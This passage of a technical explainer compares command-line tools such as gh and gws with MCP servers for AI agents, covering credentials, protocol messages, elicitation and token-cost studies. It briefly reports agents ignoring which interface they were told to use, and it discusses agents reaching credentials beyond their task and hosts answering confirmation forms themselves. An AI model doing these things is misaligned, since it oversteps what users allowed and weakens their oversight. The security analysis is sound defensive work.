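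An agent that doesn't know the arguments can run `gws schema drive.files.list`, which prints them along with the OAuth scopes the operation requires. The output serves the same purpose as `--help` and matches the API exactly.

Poehnelt thinks input checks are the most underrated part of the design. "Humans make typos, while agents hallucinate," Poehnelt writes. A person may misspell a file's identifier, whereas a model may add part of a web request to the end of it, or invent an output path that leads out of the working folder and into the one that holds the user's login keys. `gws` rejects both of these model errors.

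The `--dry-run` flag lets an agent check a request before making it. `gws` validates the request on the user's computer and sends nothing to Google. This catches a missing or malformed argument, but not a valid request to delete the wrong file. Agents shouldn't assume the flag works the same way in every tool, because GitHub's manual says that `gh pr create --dry-run` may still push changes to the repository.

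Poehnelt offers no measurements to support this. In justinwp's Hacker News thread *You need to rewrite your CLI for AI agents* (2026), a commenter called sheept described the approach as "completely speculative". The commenter argued that looking up schemas and skills still puts a lot of text into the context window, and that because most software is built for humans, companies that make agents will have to teach them to use it anyway. The second point is a good one, and agents handle `gh` well even though it was built for people. The first is weaker, because an agent that looks up two operations loads only those two descriptions, not the whole catalogue. The input checks hardly need a benchmark to justify them, since they take very little work and a careless write to the wrong folder can do serious damage. The essay leaves open whether models do better with a block of JSON than with ten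 flags, which would have to be tested.

The design did not make it easier to log in. InfoQ's *Google Workspace CLI* reports that one user spent 45 minutes on the standard setup, accepted the recommended permissions, and got a warning that they included too many scopes, followed by an error.

Other services have made smaller changes in the same direction. Nexudus, which sells software for running coworking spaces, has a tool with a separate output mode for agents, according to its *Output Modes*. Octolens, which tracks mentions of a company online, has a tool that prints only a single JSON document when the user asks for JSON, according to its *Output modes*. A community-built tool for Microsoft 365 has a fixed list of commands and, in InfoQ's judgement, a simpler login than `gws`.

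### Does gws still have an MCP mode?

The `gws` command-line tool no longer includes an MCP server, although press coverage from its launch and Poehnelt's essay both describe a command, `gws mcp`, that turns the tool into one. In *Not Everything Needs MCP*, Sakai tried the command, got an error, and looked for the reason in the project's history. A Google developer had deleted all 1,151 lines of the server on 6 March 2026, two days after the launch.

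Sakai thinks the developers deleted the MCP server because the Workspace APIs have too many operations. Turning each one into an MCP tool produced between 200 and 400 tools, whose descriptions Sakai estimates at 40,000 to 100,000 tokens. The developers had tried a compact mode with about 26 tools shortly before the deletion. They did not give a reason in the record of the deletion, so Sakai's explanation is an inference, but a reasonable one. The developer of a replacement server listed by Socket gives the same reason. Sakai also counts at least seven bug fixes to the MCP server in the few days it existed, and those alone might have led a small project to drop it.

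The deletion is weak evidence of Google's view of MCP. On 1 May 2026, Google opened a separate Workspace MCP server to developers as a public preview, with tools for Gmail, Drive, Calendar, Chat and contacts. It presented the server and a command-line interface as parts of the same suite of agent tools.

### Where the credential lives

The user logs in to `gh` once, through the browser. According to GitHub's *gh auth login*, `gh` then stores the access token in the system's credential store, such as Keychain on a Mac. If it finds no working store, it writes the token to a plain text file. On a server with no browser, the user can supply a token in the `GH_TOKEN` environment variable, which `gh` uses instead of any stored token.

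These places differ in how well they protect an access token from someone who copies the disk, but the difference matters much less when an agent uses the tool. The agent's commands run under the user's account, so when the model runs `gh`, the program finds the access token just as it would for the user. Heise's *Control Gmail, Docs and Calendar via Terminal* notes that the Google tool encrypts its stored credentials, but the tool decrypts them whenever a command needs them. The Next Web's *Google made Gmail and Drive easier for AI agents to use* presents this as a convenience because the user logs in once and any agent that calls the tool inherits the login.

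The inherited permissions are usually far wider than the task requires. An agent that has to fix one issue needs to read that issue, push a branch and open a pull request in one repository. A user who gives `gh` a classic personal access token, the older of GitHub's two kinds, must include at least the scopes `repo`, `read:org` and `gist`. The `repo` scope covers reading and writing in every repository the user can access, including private ones. The agent could therefore delete a branch in an unrelated project, and GitHub would accept the request as a valid one from the user. The agent can't exceed the user's own rights or the token's scopes, but for many users these limits don't restrict it much.

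Through the shell, the agent can normally also use the same person's credentials for services other than GitHub, such as a cloud provider login or a database password in a settings file, unless the scaffolding confines it to a sandbox or a list of approved commands. It can also copy a credential. For example, `gh auth token` prints the access token as text, which then stays in the context window and in any log of the session.

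Since October 2026, GitHub users can opt in to a preview in which `gh` holds a short-lived access token and renews it automatically. A thief who obtains only the access token can use it just until it expires. The agent keeps its access because `gh` renews the token for any command that needs it.

A newer fine-grained access token suits the single-issue job better, because the user can restrict it to one repository and a few permissions and pass it to the agent in `GH_TOKEN`. The user also has to remove the old login from the machine, because a command that clears the variable would fall back on it. Alier Forment and colleagues guarded against this in their experiment by pointing the shell at an empty configuration folder for the runs in which agents were supposed to use MCP. An agent that tried `gh` anyway would then fail visibly.

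### Where the command line falls short

To run a command-line tool, an agent needs a shell and a file system. Many agents have neither, and an assistant in a phone app usually doesn't. Anthropic's *Building agents that reach production systems with MCP* (2026) calls this the hard limit of command-line tools, and recommends them for local work and for cloud platforms that provide a container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. Anthropic created MCP and has an interest in the comparison, but Zechner (2025), a programmer who built the same tool in both forms to compare them, makes the same point. Zechner adds that some services have no usable command-line tool, that some command-line tools print too much output, and that tools that must keep information between calls are easier to build as MCP servers.

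Prompts for input can stall an agent. When a person leaves out the title, `gh pr create` prompts for one and waits. If the scaffolding runs the command in a simulated terminal, the program may wait for input until the scaffolding's time limit expires. Passing `--title` and `--body` avoids the prompts. GitHub's *gh environment* also lists a variable, `GH_PROMPT_DISABLED`, that turns off all prompts.

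The shell can also cause problems because it gives some characters a special meaning. Programmers often put function names between backticks, but in a shell, a backtick inside double quotation marks starts a command. A pull request description with a function's name in backticks can therefore make the shell try to run a program of that name. The model can avoid this by writing the description to a file and passing the file with `--body-file`. MCP tool calls don't have this problem because they never go through a shell.

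Output also changes from one version to the next. A recent copy of GitHub's *gh-issue-view* manual page lists the fields `blockedBy` and `blocking`, which an older copy lacks. Additions like these are harmless, but a tool's developers may also rename or reorder columns, and few promise not to. A model that reads the output directly can usually handle these changes, but a script it wrote earlier to extract the third column will keep doing so even if that column now contains different data. JSON output is safer because the script selects fields by name.

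Inherited logins work worst when an agent serves more than one person. In *Lesson 16*, Osmani considers the shell's existing permissions acceptable for an agent with one user, but recommends MCP with separate authorisation for each person when there are several. Suppose a company installs one agent on a server, logs it in to GitHub under one account, and lets twenty employees send it requests. All twenty can then reach everything that account can, including repositories some of them have no right to read, and GitHub records every change under that account. The company could run each person's commands with their own access token in `GH_TOKEN`, but it would have to build and secure that arrangement itself. `gws` once supported multiple accounts, but its developers removed that feature within days of the launch, according to NewReleases' *googleworkspace/cli v0.7.0*.

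## What happens when an agent calls an MCP server?

An agent in a phone app has no shell to run `gh` in, but it can still fix the GitHub issue if the app can connect to GitHub's MCP server. The server carries out the operations, and the app only has to exchange messages with it in a set format.

### Host, client and server

MCP divides the work between a host, its clients and the servers. The host is the application the user opens, such as Claude Code, and it includes the scaffolding. The host creates a client for each server the user connects, and each client is a component that communicates only with its own server. Someone who has connected GitHub, a calendar and a database is running one host with three clients.

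The host keeps the conversation history, controls which servers may connect and obtains the user's consent. Under the Model Context Protocol's design principles, a server should receive only the context it needs, and should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. GitHub's server therefore receives the arguments of each call but not the user's original request. However, the model writes those arguments, so it can copy a line from the user's calendar into a pull request description, and the protocol has no way to detect this.

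A server can offer tools, resources and prompts. Tools are operations the model may decide to call, such as `create_pull_request`. Resources are data with an address, such as a file in a repository, and the application usually chooses which ones to put in the context window. Prompts are templates that the user picks, often from a menu. A code host might offer one called "fix an issue" that asks for the issue number and fills in the rest of the instructions. Agents rely mostly on tools, because the model can call them without waiting for the user or the application to select them.

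### The messages behind one pull request

MCP messages follow JSON-RPC, an older, simple format for asking another program to run something. A request has an `id`, a `method` that names the operation, and `params` with its inputs. The response repeats the `id` so the client can match it to the request.

For the GitHub job, the exchange runs like this:

1. The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns its tools with their schemas.
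2. The host includes those schemas in its next request to the model, along with the tools of any other connected servers.
3. The model replies with a tool call.
4. The host passes the call to the right client, which sends it to the server as a `tools/call` request.
5. The server makes the matching request to GitHub's API and returns the result.
6. The host adds the result to the conversation history and calls the model again.

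Cut down to a single tool, the server's answer in step 1 might look like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "tools": [{
      "name": "create_pull_request",
      "description": "Open a pull request.",
      "inputSchema": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {
          "owner": {"type": "string"},
          "repo": {"type": "string"},
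          "title": {"type": "string"},
          "body": {"type": "string"},
          "head": {"type": "string"},
          "base": {"type": "string"}
        },
        "required": ["owner", "repo", "title", "head", "base"]
      }
    }],
    "ttlMs": 300000,
    "cacheScope": "private"
  }
}
```

Suppose the agent has already read the issue and committed its fix through other tools. The model now calls `create_pull_request`, and the client sends the following request, abbreviated here, in the format that MCP has used since July 2026:

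```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Authorization: Bearer YOUR-ACCESS-TOKEN
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: create_pull_request
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {
   "name": "create_pull_request",
   "arguments": {
     "owner": "octocat", "repo": "Hello-World",
     "title": "Fix the bug", "body": "Fixes #1347",
     "head": "fix-1347", "base": "main"},
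   "_meta": {
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
       {"name": "my-app", "version": "1.0"},
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities":
       {"elicitation": {}}}}}
```

The first line sends the request to the server's MCP address. The headers below it give the access token, the kind of request, the name of the tool and the protocol version. Everything after the blank line is the JSON-RPC message. The model chose the tool and wrote the `arguments`, where `head` is the branch with the fix and `base` is the branch that should receive it. The client added the rest, including the `_meta` block, which identifies the application and lists the optional features it supports. This client supports `elicitation`, which means it can pass the server's requests for input on to the user.

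If all goes well, the server answers:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      {"type": "text", "text": "{\"number\": 1348, \"state\": \"open\"}"}
    ],
    "structuredContent": {"number": 1348, "state": "open"},
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The same data appears twice in a tool's result, as structured fields and as plain text, because the specification recommends a text copy for older clients. In the Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap, the maintainers acknowledge that having both has confused developers and led them to build clients and servers that behave differently, and they plan to redesign the result format. If a server publishes a schema for a tool's output, its structured results must match that schema, and clients should check that they do.

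Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error. If the client requests a tool that doesn't exist or sends a malformed request, the server returns a protocol error, which a model can rarely fix. If the request is valid but the operation fails, for example because the branch `fix-1347` does not exist, the server returns an ordinary result with `isError` set to true and an explanation. Clients should pass that explanation to the model so it can correct the arguments and try again.

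Tool names need to be unique only within a server, so two connected servers may each have a tool called `search`. The host has to tell the two apart, for instance by adding a prefix to each tool's name. It can't safely use the name each server gives itself as the prefix, because two servers may have the same name.

### Local and remote servers

According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Anthropic first designed MCP for a single application communicating with a server on the same computer. The host starts this local server as a process and exchanges messages with it through standard input and standard output, the channels command-line programs use to receive typed text and print results. These messages don't cross a network, although the server usually needs one to reach the service's API.

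The user installs a local server, sometimes with one click through a package format called MCP Bundle. They normally run it under their own account, so it can reach much the same files as `gh` can. When the developer publishes a new version, the user's copy doesn't change until the update is installed. Many configurations weaken this protection by fetching the newest version whenever the host starts.

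The provider of a service, or another company, runs a remote server on its own machines, and clients connect to it over HTTP. The user adds an address and logs in without installing anything, so a phone app can use a remote server. The operator can update the server for everyone at once. Users get bug fixes immediately, but the tools may also change after a user has approved them.

Local servers remain the natural choice for software on the user's own computer. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) mentions official servers for the 3D program Blender and the video editor DaVinci Resolve Studio. Supporting both local and remote servers creates extra work for the protocol's developers. Local servers communicate over standard input and output, which have no headers or status codes, so any feature that uses them needs a second design. The maintainers hope to avoid this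 duplication by running HTTP over standard input and output.

### Why sessions and the handshake went away

Until July 2026, a client had to start by sending the server an `initialize` request, so that the two could exchange the versions and features each supported. A remote server then issued a session identifier, which the client attached to every later request.

This works well on one machine, but a busy service runs copies of its server on many machines, behind a load balancer that distributes the requests. If one machine issued the session identifier, the others have no record of it. Operators therefore had to send every request in a session to the same machine, an arrangement called sticky sessions, and keep the session data in a store that all the machines shared.

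The 2026-07-28 revision removed both the handshake and the session. Each request now carries the client's version and capabilities, as in the `_meta` block above, so any machine can answer any request and the load balancer can distribute requests in turn. A client can send a `server/discover` request to learn a server's features in advance, but it doesn't have to. The requests are somewhat longer, but the model never reads `_meta`, so the extra text uses none of its tokens.

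Some tools still have to remember things between calls, such as what is in a shopping basket. In the new version, the agent calls a tool such as `create_basket` and gets back a handle, an identifier such as `bsk_a1b2c3`, which it includes as an ordinary argument when it calls `add_item`. The maintainers report in the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement that this works better than a hidden session, because the model can see the handle and carry it from one tool to another. However, the model loses the handle if scaffolding replaces old history with a summary that omits it. The specification's design advice is that the tool's description should state how long a handle lasts, and that a call with an expired handle should return an error the model can understand. A server with logins should also check the caller's rights on every call, because having a handle doesn't prove that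 the caller is allowed to use the basket.

Because the method and tool name are in the headers, a gateway that an operator places in front of a server to filter and route traffic can let `get_issue` through and refuse `delete_repository` without opening the message body. Servers must reject a request if its headers and body don't match. Otherwise a client could name a harmless tool in the header and call a dangerous one in the body. Developers can also have clients copy a tool's arguments into headers, for instance to route a database query to the right region, but they should not do this with passwords or access tokens, because every gateway along the way can read them.

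Clients can also cache tool lists. In the `tools/list` response above, `ttlMs` means the list stays fresh for 300,000 milliseconds, or five minutes. The `private` setting prevents shared caches from giving one user's list to another, because a server may show each user only the tools that their permissions allow. Servers should list their tools in the same order every time so that the start of each request to the model stays the same and the model's provider can charge its lower, cached rate.

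Since the revision, a client that loses its connection during a call can no longer reconnect to collect the rest of the response. It has to send the call again as a new request, according to the Model Context Protocol changelog, even though the first attempt may already have taken effect. The agent in the example would only get an error, because GitHub refuses a second pull request for the same two branches. But a tool that sends mail or places orders could act twice unless its developer has guarded against it.

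For work that takes minutes, an optional extension called Tasks lets the server return a task handle, which the client uses to check on the task while the agent does other things. Anthropic made Tasks generally available in Claude in November 2026 (Anthropic, *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude*, 2026).

Old and new MCP software can't work together without a fallback. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, a client built with the project's C# software development kit tries `server/discover` first and returns to the old handshake if the server doesn't support it.

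### How a server asks the user a question

Sometimes a server needs an answer from the user before it can finish a call. GitHub, for example, can require the user to type a repository's name before an agent deletes it, according to 凤凰网's *Claude的MCP迎来升级* (2026), a Chinese news report on new Claude features. MCP handles such questions with Multi Round-Trip Requests, another part of the July revision.

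Suppose the client sends a `tools/call` request for a tool named `delete_repository`. The server deletes nothing yet and replies:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
      "confirm_name": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
          "message": "Type the repository's name to delete it.",
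          "requestedSchema": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": {"name": {"type": "string"}},
            "required": ["name"]
          }
        }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "eyJzdGVwIjox..."
  }
}
```

That ends the first request. The client shows the user a form with this message, and the user types "Hello-World". The client then repeats the original call under a new `id`, with the same arguments and two additions:

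```json
"inputResponses": {
  "confirm_name": {
    "action": "accept",
    "content": {"name": "Hello-World"}
  }
},
"requestState": "eyJzdGVwIjox..."
```

The server checks that the typed name matches the repository's, deletes the repository and returns a result marked `complete`. If it needs more information, it can return `input_required` again.

The server doesn't have to store anything while it waits for the user to answer. It writes whatever it will need into `requestState`, and the client returns that string unchanged, so a different machine can finish the request. Previously, as Google explains, the server had to keep a connection open to ask the user anything. This was an obstacle for Supabase, a database host whose MCP server already ran without sessions. Its head of product, Inian Parameshwaran, says in the release announcement that the new method lets Supabase's tools check with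 the user before creating a project that costs money or running a query that deletes data.

Because `requestState` passes through the client, someone could tamper with it. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* requires servers to treat it as if an attacker controlled it, and to protect it cryptographically if it affects permissions. Servers should also tie the string to one user and one request and give it a short expiry time, to stop anyone from reusing it elsewhere. The same user could still submit it twice before it expires, so a server that redeems vouchers, for example, has to keep its own record of those it has already accepted.

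A server may send an elicitation request only while it is handling a request from the client, and only if the client has declared support for `elicitation`. It isn't guaranteed an answer, and it can't tell who supplied one. The specification allows a client to gather the input "from the user or other sources", so a badly built host could fill in the repository's name by itself. The form is therefore a good safeguard against an agent's mistakes if the host behaves properly, but it offers little protection against a host that doesn't.

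### Deprecated features and the next release

The July revision also deprecated several features, which still work but should not be adopted in new software. Roots lets a client send the server a list of the folders it should work in. Servers should now take folders as tool arguments or read them from their settings. Sampling lets a server use the host's language model, but a server that needs a model should now call a provider's API directly. Logging sends a server's diagnostic messages to the client through the protocol, and ordinary logging tools can replace it. The maintainers also deprecated one of the methods clients use to register for authorisation.

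A new policy guarantees at least twelve months between deprecation and removal, or at least 90 days for active security risks, according to Real Python (2026). Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* allows these four to be removed in the first revision on or after 28 July 2027, which on the current schedule would be the September 2027 release. The notice period is less clear for HTTP+SSE, an older way of reaching remote servers that the project replaced in 2025. *Deprecated Features* allows its removal three months after the policy becomes final, while the release announcement mentions a year.

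Developers who had built on sessions got no such notice. The maintainers locked the draft on 21 May 2026 and published the final version ten weeks later. They wrote in a post on the draft (Model Context Protocol, 2026) that they do not intend breaking changes to be the norm, and that developers who write software for the 2026-07-28 version should be able to adopt later revisions without rewriting their connection code.

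The Model Context Protocol's maintainers have moved the next release from December 2026 to 30 March 2027. Proposals must be final two and a half months before the release, and the maintainers will move late ones to a later release rather than delay the whole specification. Besides the new result format, they are working on a way for clients to load tools as needed and on better support for agents that act while their user is away.

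### Adoption

By late November 2026, developers had downloaded the project's software kits more than 5 billion times, including over 4.5 billion in the past year, according to Soria Parra and Delimarsky. Downloads exceeded 700 million in the 30 days to 23 November, up from more than 90 million in November 2025. More than 2,500 people have contributed to the project.

Counts of actual calls measure use better than downloads do. In August 2026, ChatGPT users made 98 times as many MCP tool calls as in January, and the number had more than doubled in a month, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026). A multiple that large suggests a low starting point, so a share is easier to interpret. Austin Parker of Honeycomb, which makes software for monitoring other software, says in the release announcement that agents now make nearly 20% of the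 interactive queries on its service each month.

### What MCP does not standardise

MCP leaves the design of tools to each developer, so servers for similar services can differ widely. For example, GitLab calls pull requests "merge requests", and a GitLab server's tool for opening one may take quite different arguments from the tool on GitHub's server. A model can read the new schema and adapt, but a script written for GitHub's server would need changes.

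The protocol also sets no standard for how useful a server's tools must be. The ServiceNow server that Bechard and colleagues tested, for example, lacked the tools for most of their tasks. The project's conformance suite scores the software kits, and a server built with a kit that has a perfect score can still have poor tools.

A client also cannot verify that a server is honest. It can check that a result has the declared fields, but a tool described as reading an issue could also send the issue's text to a stranger, and the result would look the same. Servers can label a tool as read-only, but the specification requires clients to distrust the label unless they already trust the server. It also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but the host's developers decide whether users get that chance.

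## Which costs less and works better, the command line or an MCP server?

The cost of an agent's task depends on the tool descriptions in its context, how many turns it takes, how much text each result adds and what else the scaffolding sends. In the more careful tests, the descriptions have usually mattered less than the other factors. Many developers concluded that MCP is more expensive because of the descriptions alone. An agent that opens a pull request through GitHub's MCP server normally has a description of every tool on that server in its context, while an agent that runs `gh` has almost none.

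### What a tool catalogue costs

The scaffolding resends everything on every turn, so a catalogue of S tokens adds S × n input tokens over a job of n turns. With S at 10,000 and n at 20, that is 200,000 tokens. If the provider bills repeated text at a tenth of the normal price, the catalogue costs as much as 10,000 full-price tokens on the first turn and 1,000 on each of the other 19, or 29,000 in total.

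These figures are illustrative, and real catalogues vary widely in size. Willison (2025), a co-creator of the web framework Django, wrote in August 2025 that GitHub's MCP server added 93 tools and 55,000 tokens. Checkly's *CLIs are more token-efficient than MCP. Or are they?* gives 17,800 tokens for GitHub's server and 5,900 for the 48 tools of Playwright, a program that controls a web browser. At 55,000 tokens, a job of 20 turns would send 1.1 million tokens of descriptions, which after the discount would cost as much as 159,500 tokens at full price.

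The cost per job also depends on the model. Li and colleagues ran a networking task with 60 tools that took about ten rounds of tool selection, with caching from the second round on. It cost $1.00 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.09 with GPT-5.2, partly because each round took 92,924 tokens on the first model and 27,100 on the second.

Caching lowers the price, but the model still has to choose from the full catalogue of tools. As Li and colleagues added tools, the model chose the wrong one more often, and the share of requests in which it called no tool rose from 8% to 19%. With 120 tools, Qwen3-MAX took more than 100 seconds to pick one and write its arguments.

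A catalogue can also reduce total token use if it saves enough turns. Suppose each turn adds 2,000 tokens of history. An agent with a 10,000-token catalogue that finishes in 8 turns sends 136,000 tokens in total, while an agent with no catalogue that needs 14 turns sends 182,000.

### Where the 35-times figure comes from

Alier Forment and colleagues say the most widely circulated estimate is that MCP uses 35 times as many tokens as the command line. The estimate appears in MindStudio's *MCP Servers Use 35x More Tokens Than CLI Tools*, which was online by May 2026. MindStudio, which sells a platform for building agents, attributes the test behind the estimate to "someone". It doesn't name the task, model, scaffolding or MCP server and gives no data, so nobody can repeat the test.

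The number may come from a February 2026 test by Jannik Reinhard, an IT architect. An agent had to list the devices that broke company rules in Intune, Microsoft's device-management service. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (Fathima, 2026) reports that the agent used about 145,000 tokens through an MCP server and about 4,150 with command-line tools, or about 35 times as many through MCP. MindStudio doesn't mention Reinhard, so the match could be a coincidence.

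MindStudio also states that reliability fell from 100% to 72% on harder tasks, and suggests that MCP's strict call format gives a struggling model more ways to fail. Scalekit's *MCP is up to 32× more expensive than CLI* (March 2026) reports the same two percentages, but all seven failures in its 25 MCP runs occurred because the connection to GitHub's server timed out. If MindStudio took its percentages from Scalekit, it mistook a network problem for a weakness of the protocol.

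Scalekit's own test is much better documented, and its code is public. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4 answered five read-only questions about a GitHub repository, five times each, in three set-ups: with `gh`, with `gh` and a short skill file, and with GitHub's MCP server and its 43 tools. Finding the repository's language and licence took a median of 1,365 tokens with plain `gh` and 44,026 with MCP, about 32 times as many. Finding the latest release and its dependencies took a median of 8,750 tokens with plain `gh` and 37,402 with MCP, about 4 times as many.

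The ratios are plausible for questions this short, because when an agent needs only one or two calls, the catalogue makes up nearly all of the text it sends. The ratio shrinks as the agent does more work of its own. MyClaw's *The MCP Token Trap* also gives a figure of 35 times in its headline, but calls it a worst case and puts typical use at four to eight times.

Scalekit's monthly cost estimate is less reliable. It gives $3.20 for 10,000 operations on the command line and $55.20 with MCP, figures that Fathima repeats. But at the stated price of $3 per million input tokens, 10,000 runs would cost about $41 for the cheapest command-line task and about $968 for the cheapest MCP task. A discount for cached text wouldn't explain either difference. Scalekit sells authentication for MCP and was building a gateway to reduce the overhead it had measured, so it had a commercial interest in both halves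 of its argument.

### One tool in both forms

For a fairer comparison, Zechner (2025), in *MCP vs CLI*, wrote command-line and MCP versions of the same program, `terminalcp`. It lets an agent operate other terminal programs, such as a debugger that waits for typed input. Zechner compared both versions with `tmux` and `screen`, two older programs that serve the same purpose and are covered in models' training data.

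Claude Code attempted three tasks ten times with each of the four tools, for a total of 120 runs. It had to find out why a program crashed, type code into a live Python session, and operate a second coding agent, switching that agent to another model and collecting its answer.

Both versions of `terminalcp` succeeded every time. The MCP version took 51 minutes in total and cost $19.45, and the command-line version took 66 minutes and cost $19.95. Zechner called the comparison "a wash".

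MCP was faster here partly because Claude Code skipped a safety check on MCP calls, and the protocol itself had little to do with the difference in time. Before running any shell command, Claude Code used a smaller model to check whether the command looked malicious. The smaller model used between 1.3 and 2 million tokens with the command-line tools and 35,000 with the MCP server.

Familiar tools did not consistently do better. `tmux` was 10 to 22% cheaper than `terminalcp` on the two simpler tasks, but `terminalcp` was 39% cheaper on the third, where its cleaner output saved tokens. `screen` never completed the third task. Zechner wrote similarly detailed instructions for all four tools and concluded that clear instructions can make up for a tool's absence from the training data.

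Zechner's server published a single tool, so the test shows what MCP costs when the catalogue is tiny but doesn't show what happens with GitHub's dozens of tools. The scores also relied on the agent's own report of success, with another copy of Claude reading the logs. Zechner did not present the test as a fully scientific evaluation.

### Seven scaffoldings and one GitHub task

In August 2026, Alier Forment and colleagues tested a large tool catalogue by having agents do the six-step GitHub job described at the start with either `gh` or GitHub's MCP server, which then had 44 tools. They used seven scaffoldings and five models, though not in every combination. After each run, a program checked the repository for the branch, the changed file and the pull request, and compared the reported file count with the right answer.

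The table gives the median number of input tokens in completed runs. Each median comes from two to four runs, and the mix of models differs somewhat between columns.

| Scaffolding | Command line | MCP | MCP ÷ command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| pi | 14,660 | not supported | – |
| Tau | 16,459 | not supported | – |
| Codex | 82,378 | 1,325,312 | 16.09 |
| Hermes | 83,954 | 70,836 | 0.84 |
| opencode | 137,800 | 130,382 | 0.95 |
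| qwen-code | 297,649 | 219,075 | 0.74 |
| Claude Code | 410,797 | 235,892 | 0.57 |

A stricter comparison uses only the cases in which the same scaffolding and model completed the task through both interfaces. In these thirteen pairs, MCP used between 0.43 and 29 times as many tokens as the command line, with a median of 0.93.

The ratio varies so much because token use depends on how many calls the model makes, as the two extremes show. With the small model Qwen3.6-27B, Codex used 83,247 tokens on the command line and 2,418,828 with MCP, because the model repeated itself over 108 tool calls and Codex sent the catalogue again with each one. With Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code used less than half as many tokens with MCP as on the command line because it needed 8 calls instead of 14, even though it sent far more schemas per request.

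The choice of scaffolding made a larger and steadier difference than the choice of interface. With both interfaces pooled, the median cost for the most expensive scaffolding was 20 times that for the cheapest. With the command line alone and no MCP server connected, it was 28 times, though the higher figure comes from only two runs. The models wrote roughly the same amount in every scaffolding, so the difference came from what the scaffolding sent them. Claude Code includes 27 tools of its own in each request and starts at around 22,000 tokens before the agent has done anything, which is more than pi uses for the whole job.

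Tau and pi are deliberately minimal programs that differ from the others in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show that MCP support makes a scaffolding expensive. They also lack features that people may want in a general assistant, and this task needed almost none of those features.

Each interface failed in 3 of 19 runs. The failed MCP runs cost more, making up 12.9% of the money spent on that interface, compared with 2.2% for the command line. With only three failures for each interface, one run can change those shares a lot. The MCP share was above 40% until the researchers found and repeated a run in which a settings file had mistakenly given the server the name of a credential instead of the credential itself. When they repeated the configurations with locally run models three times, each interface succeeded in 25 of 29 runs.

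The scaffolding qwen-code, running the model GLM-5.2, failed all four of its attempts with MCP but completed the task on the command line. This failure looks less like chance than the others, but the researchers did not establish its cause.

The study's main weakness is that most configurations with hosted models ran only once. Identical repetitions of the local configurations typically differed by a factor of 1.5, and in one case by more than 5. Nine of the thirteen ratios lie between 0.61 and 1.30, well within that variation. The test also covers only one task, on a service with both a good command-line tool and an official MCP server. The results therefore don't show which interface costs less, but they are fairly strong evidence against a fixed penalty of 35 times, or even 4 times.

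Agents also often bypassed the interface they were supposed to use. In an earlier trial, Alier Forment and colleagues connected GitHub's MCP server in 21 runs. Agents used only its tools in six runs and only the shell in another six. Telling the agents which interface to use made little difference, so for the main experiment the researchers removed the credentials for the other route. A test without this precaution may record a shell run as a cheap MCP run.

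### Questions that need filtering

Arize, which makes software for tracing and scoring agents, found that the kind of task matters too. It wrote 25 tasks for an invented GitHub project, ranging from counting open bugs to computing statistics across milestones. In 500 runs with Claude Opus 4.6, it compared GitHub's MCP server with `gh` alone and with `gh` plus one of two skills. A language model marked the answers against known solutions.

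Correctness was almost the same, at 0.834 for MCP and between 0.826 and 0.845 for the three command-line versions, with plain `gh` scoring highest. One of the skills told the agent to ask permission before risky commands, which lowered that version's score because nobody was there to answer.

On the hardest questions, MCP cost more than six times as much as the skills and took five times as long. In one task, the agent had to find the average time to close issues that people had opened and closed within the same milestone. GitHub's MCP server had no tool for that, so the agent had to fetch the issues and work through long results. With the better skill, the agent made seven calls and spent 19 cents. In the worst MCP run, it made 71 calls and spent two dollars. Only three of those calls went to the MCP server, and the rest were shell commands to process the data it had saved.

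Opening a pull request gave the opposite result. The agent averaged 8 calls and 16 cents with MCP, compared with 22 calls and 50 cents with `gh` and the longer skill. The server has one tool for creating a branch and another for opening the pull request, so the model had little to work out.

This pattern explains much of the disagreement between the published tests. Scalekit asked short questions, for which the catalogue is most of the cost, while Alier Forment and colleagues set a job that closely matches the server's tools. Someone who measured only the milestone question would reasonably conclude that MCP is a very poor choice, but might prefer it if they had measured only pull requests.

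### The same operations in two notations

A comparison of `gh` with GitHub's server changes several things at once: the operations on offer, the model's familiarity with them, the ability to combine commands and the way the model writes each request. Shi, Pang and Li (2026), in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, isolated the last of these, along with the wording of the descriptions and of the replies. They defined one set of operations for each test environment and presented it to the model either as MCP-style tools or as typed commands. Here is one action in a simulated shop, in both notations:

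```
{"name": "webshop__click", "arguments": {"target": "next >"}}

bench webshop click --target 'next >'
```

The same program then checked and executed the action, whichever notation the model had used. Six models attempted 334 tasks in both notations. The tasks were household chores in ALFWorld, shopping in WebShop and science experiments in ScienceWorld, all of which are text simulations.

Commands scored higher than MCP notation in ten of the eighteen combinations of model and environment, and lower in the other eight. The largest gap by far was for Qwen3-14B on ALFWorld, where it scored 56.7 with commands and 20.1 with MCP. In the other seventeen combinations, the two scores were within about eleven points of each other. On WebShop, for example, Qwen3-14B scored 59.5 with commands and 64.4 with MCP.

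Some failures came from the notation itself. In WebShop, a model put the search phrase "men's dress shirts" in single quotation marks, so the apostrophe ended the text early and made the command invalid. The model tried again without the apostrophe but ran out of steps. The MCP run succeeded, though the two runs also differed in their later choices. In ALFWorld, a model using MCP left out the `arguments` field and wrote the values one level too high. Strict modes like OpenAI's are designed to prevent such errors.

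But such slips can't explain the large ALFWorld gap, because Qwen3-14B made invalid or failed attempts at the same rate in both notations, 22.6%. The notation also changed which valid actions models chose, and a different early choice led to a different history. In 94.3% of the paired runs, the two versions diverged, usually near the start.

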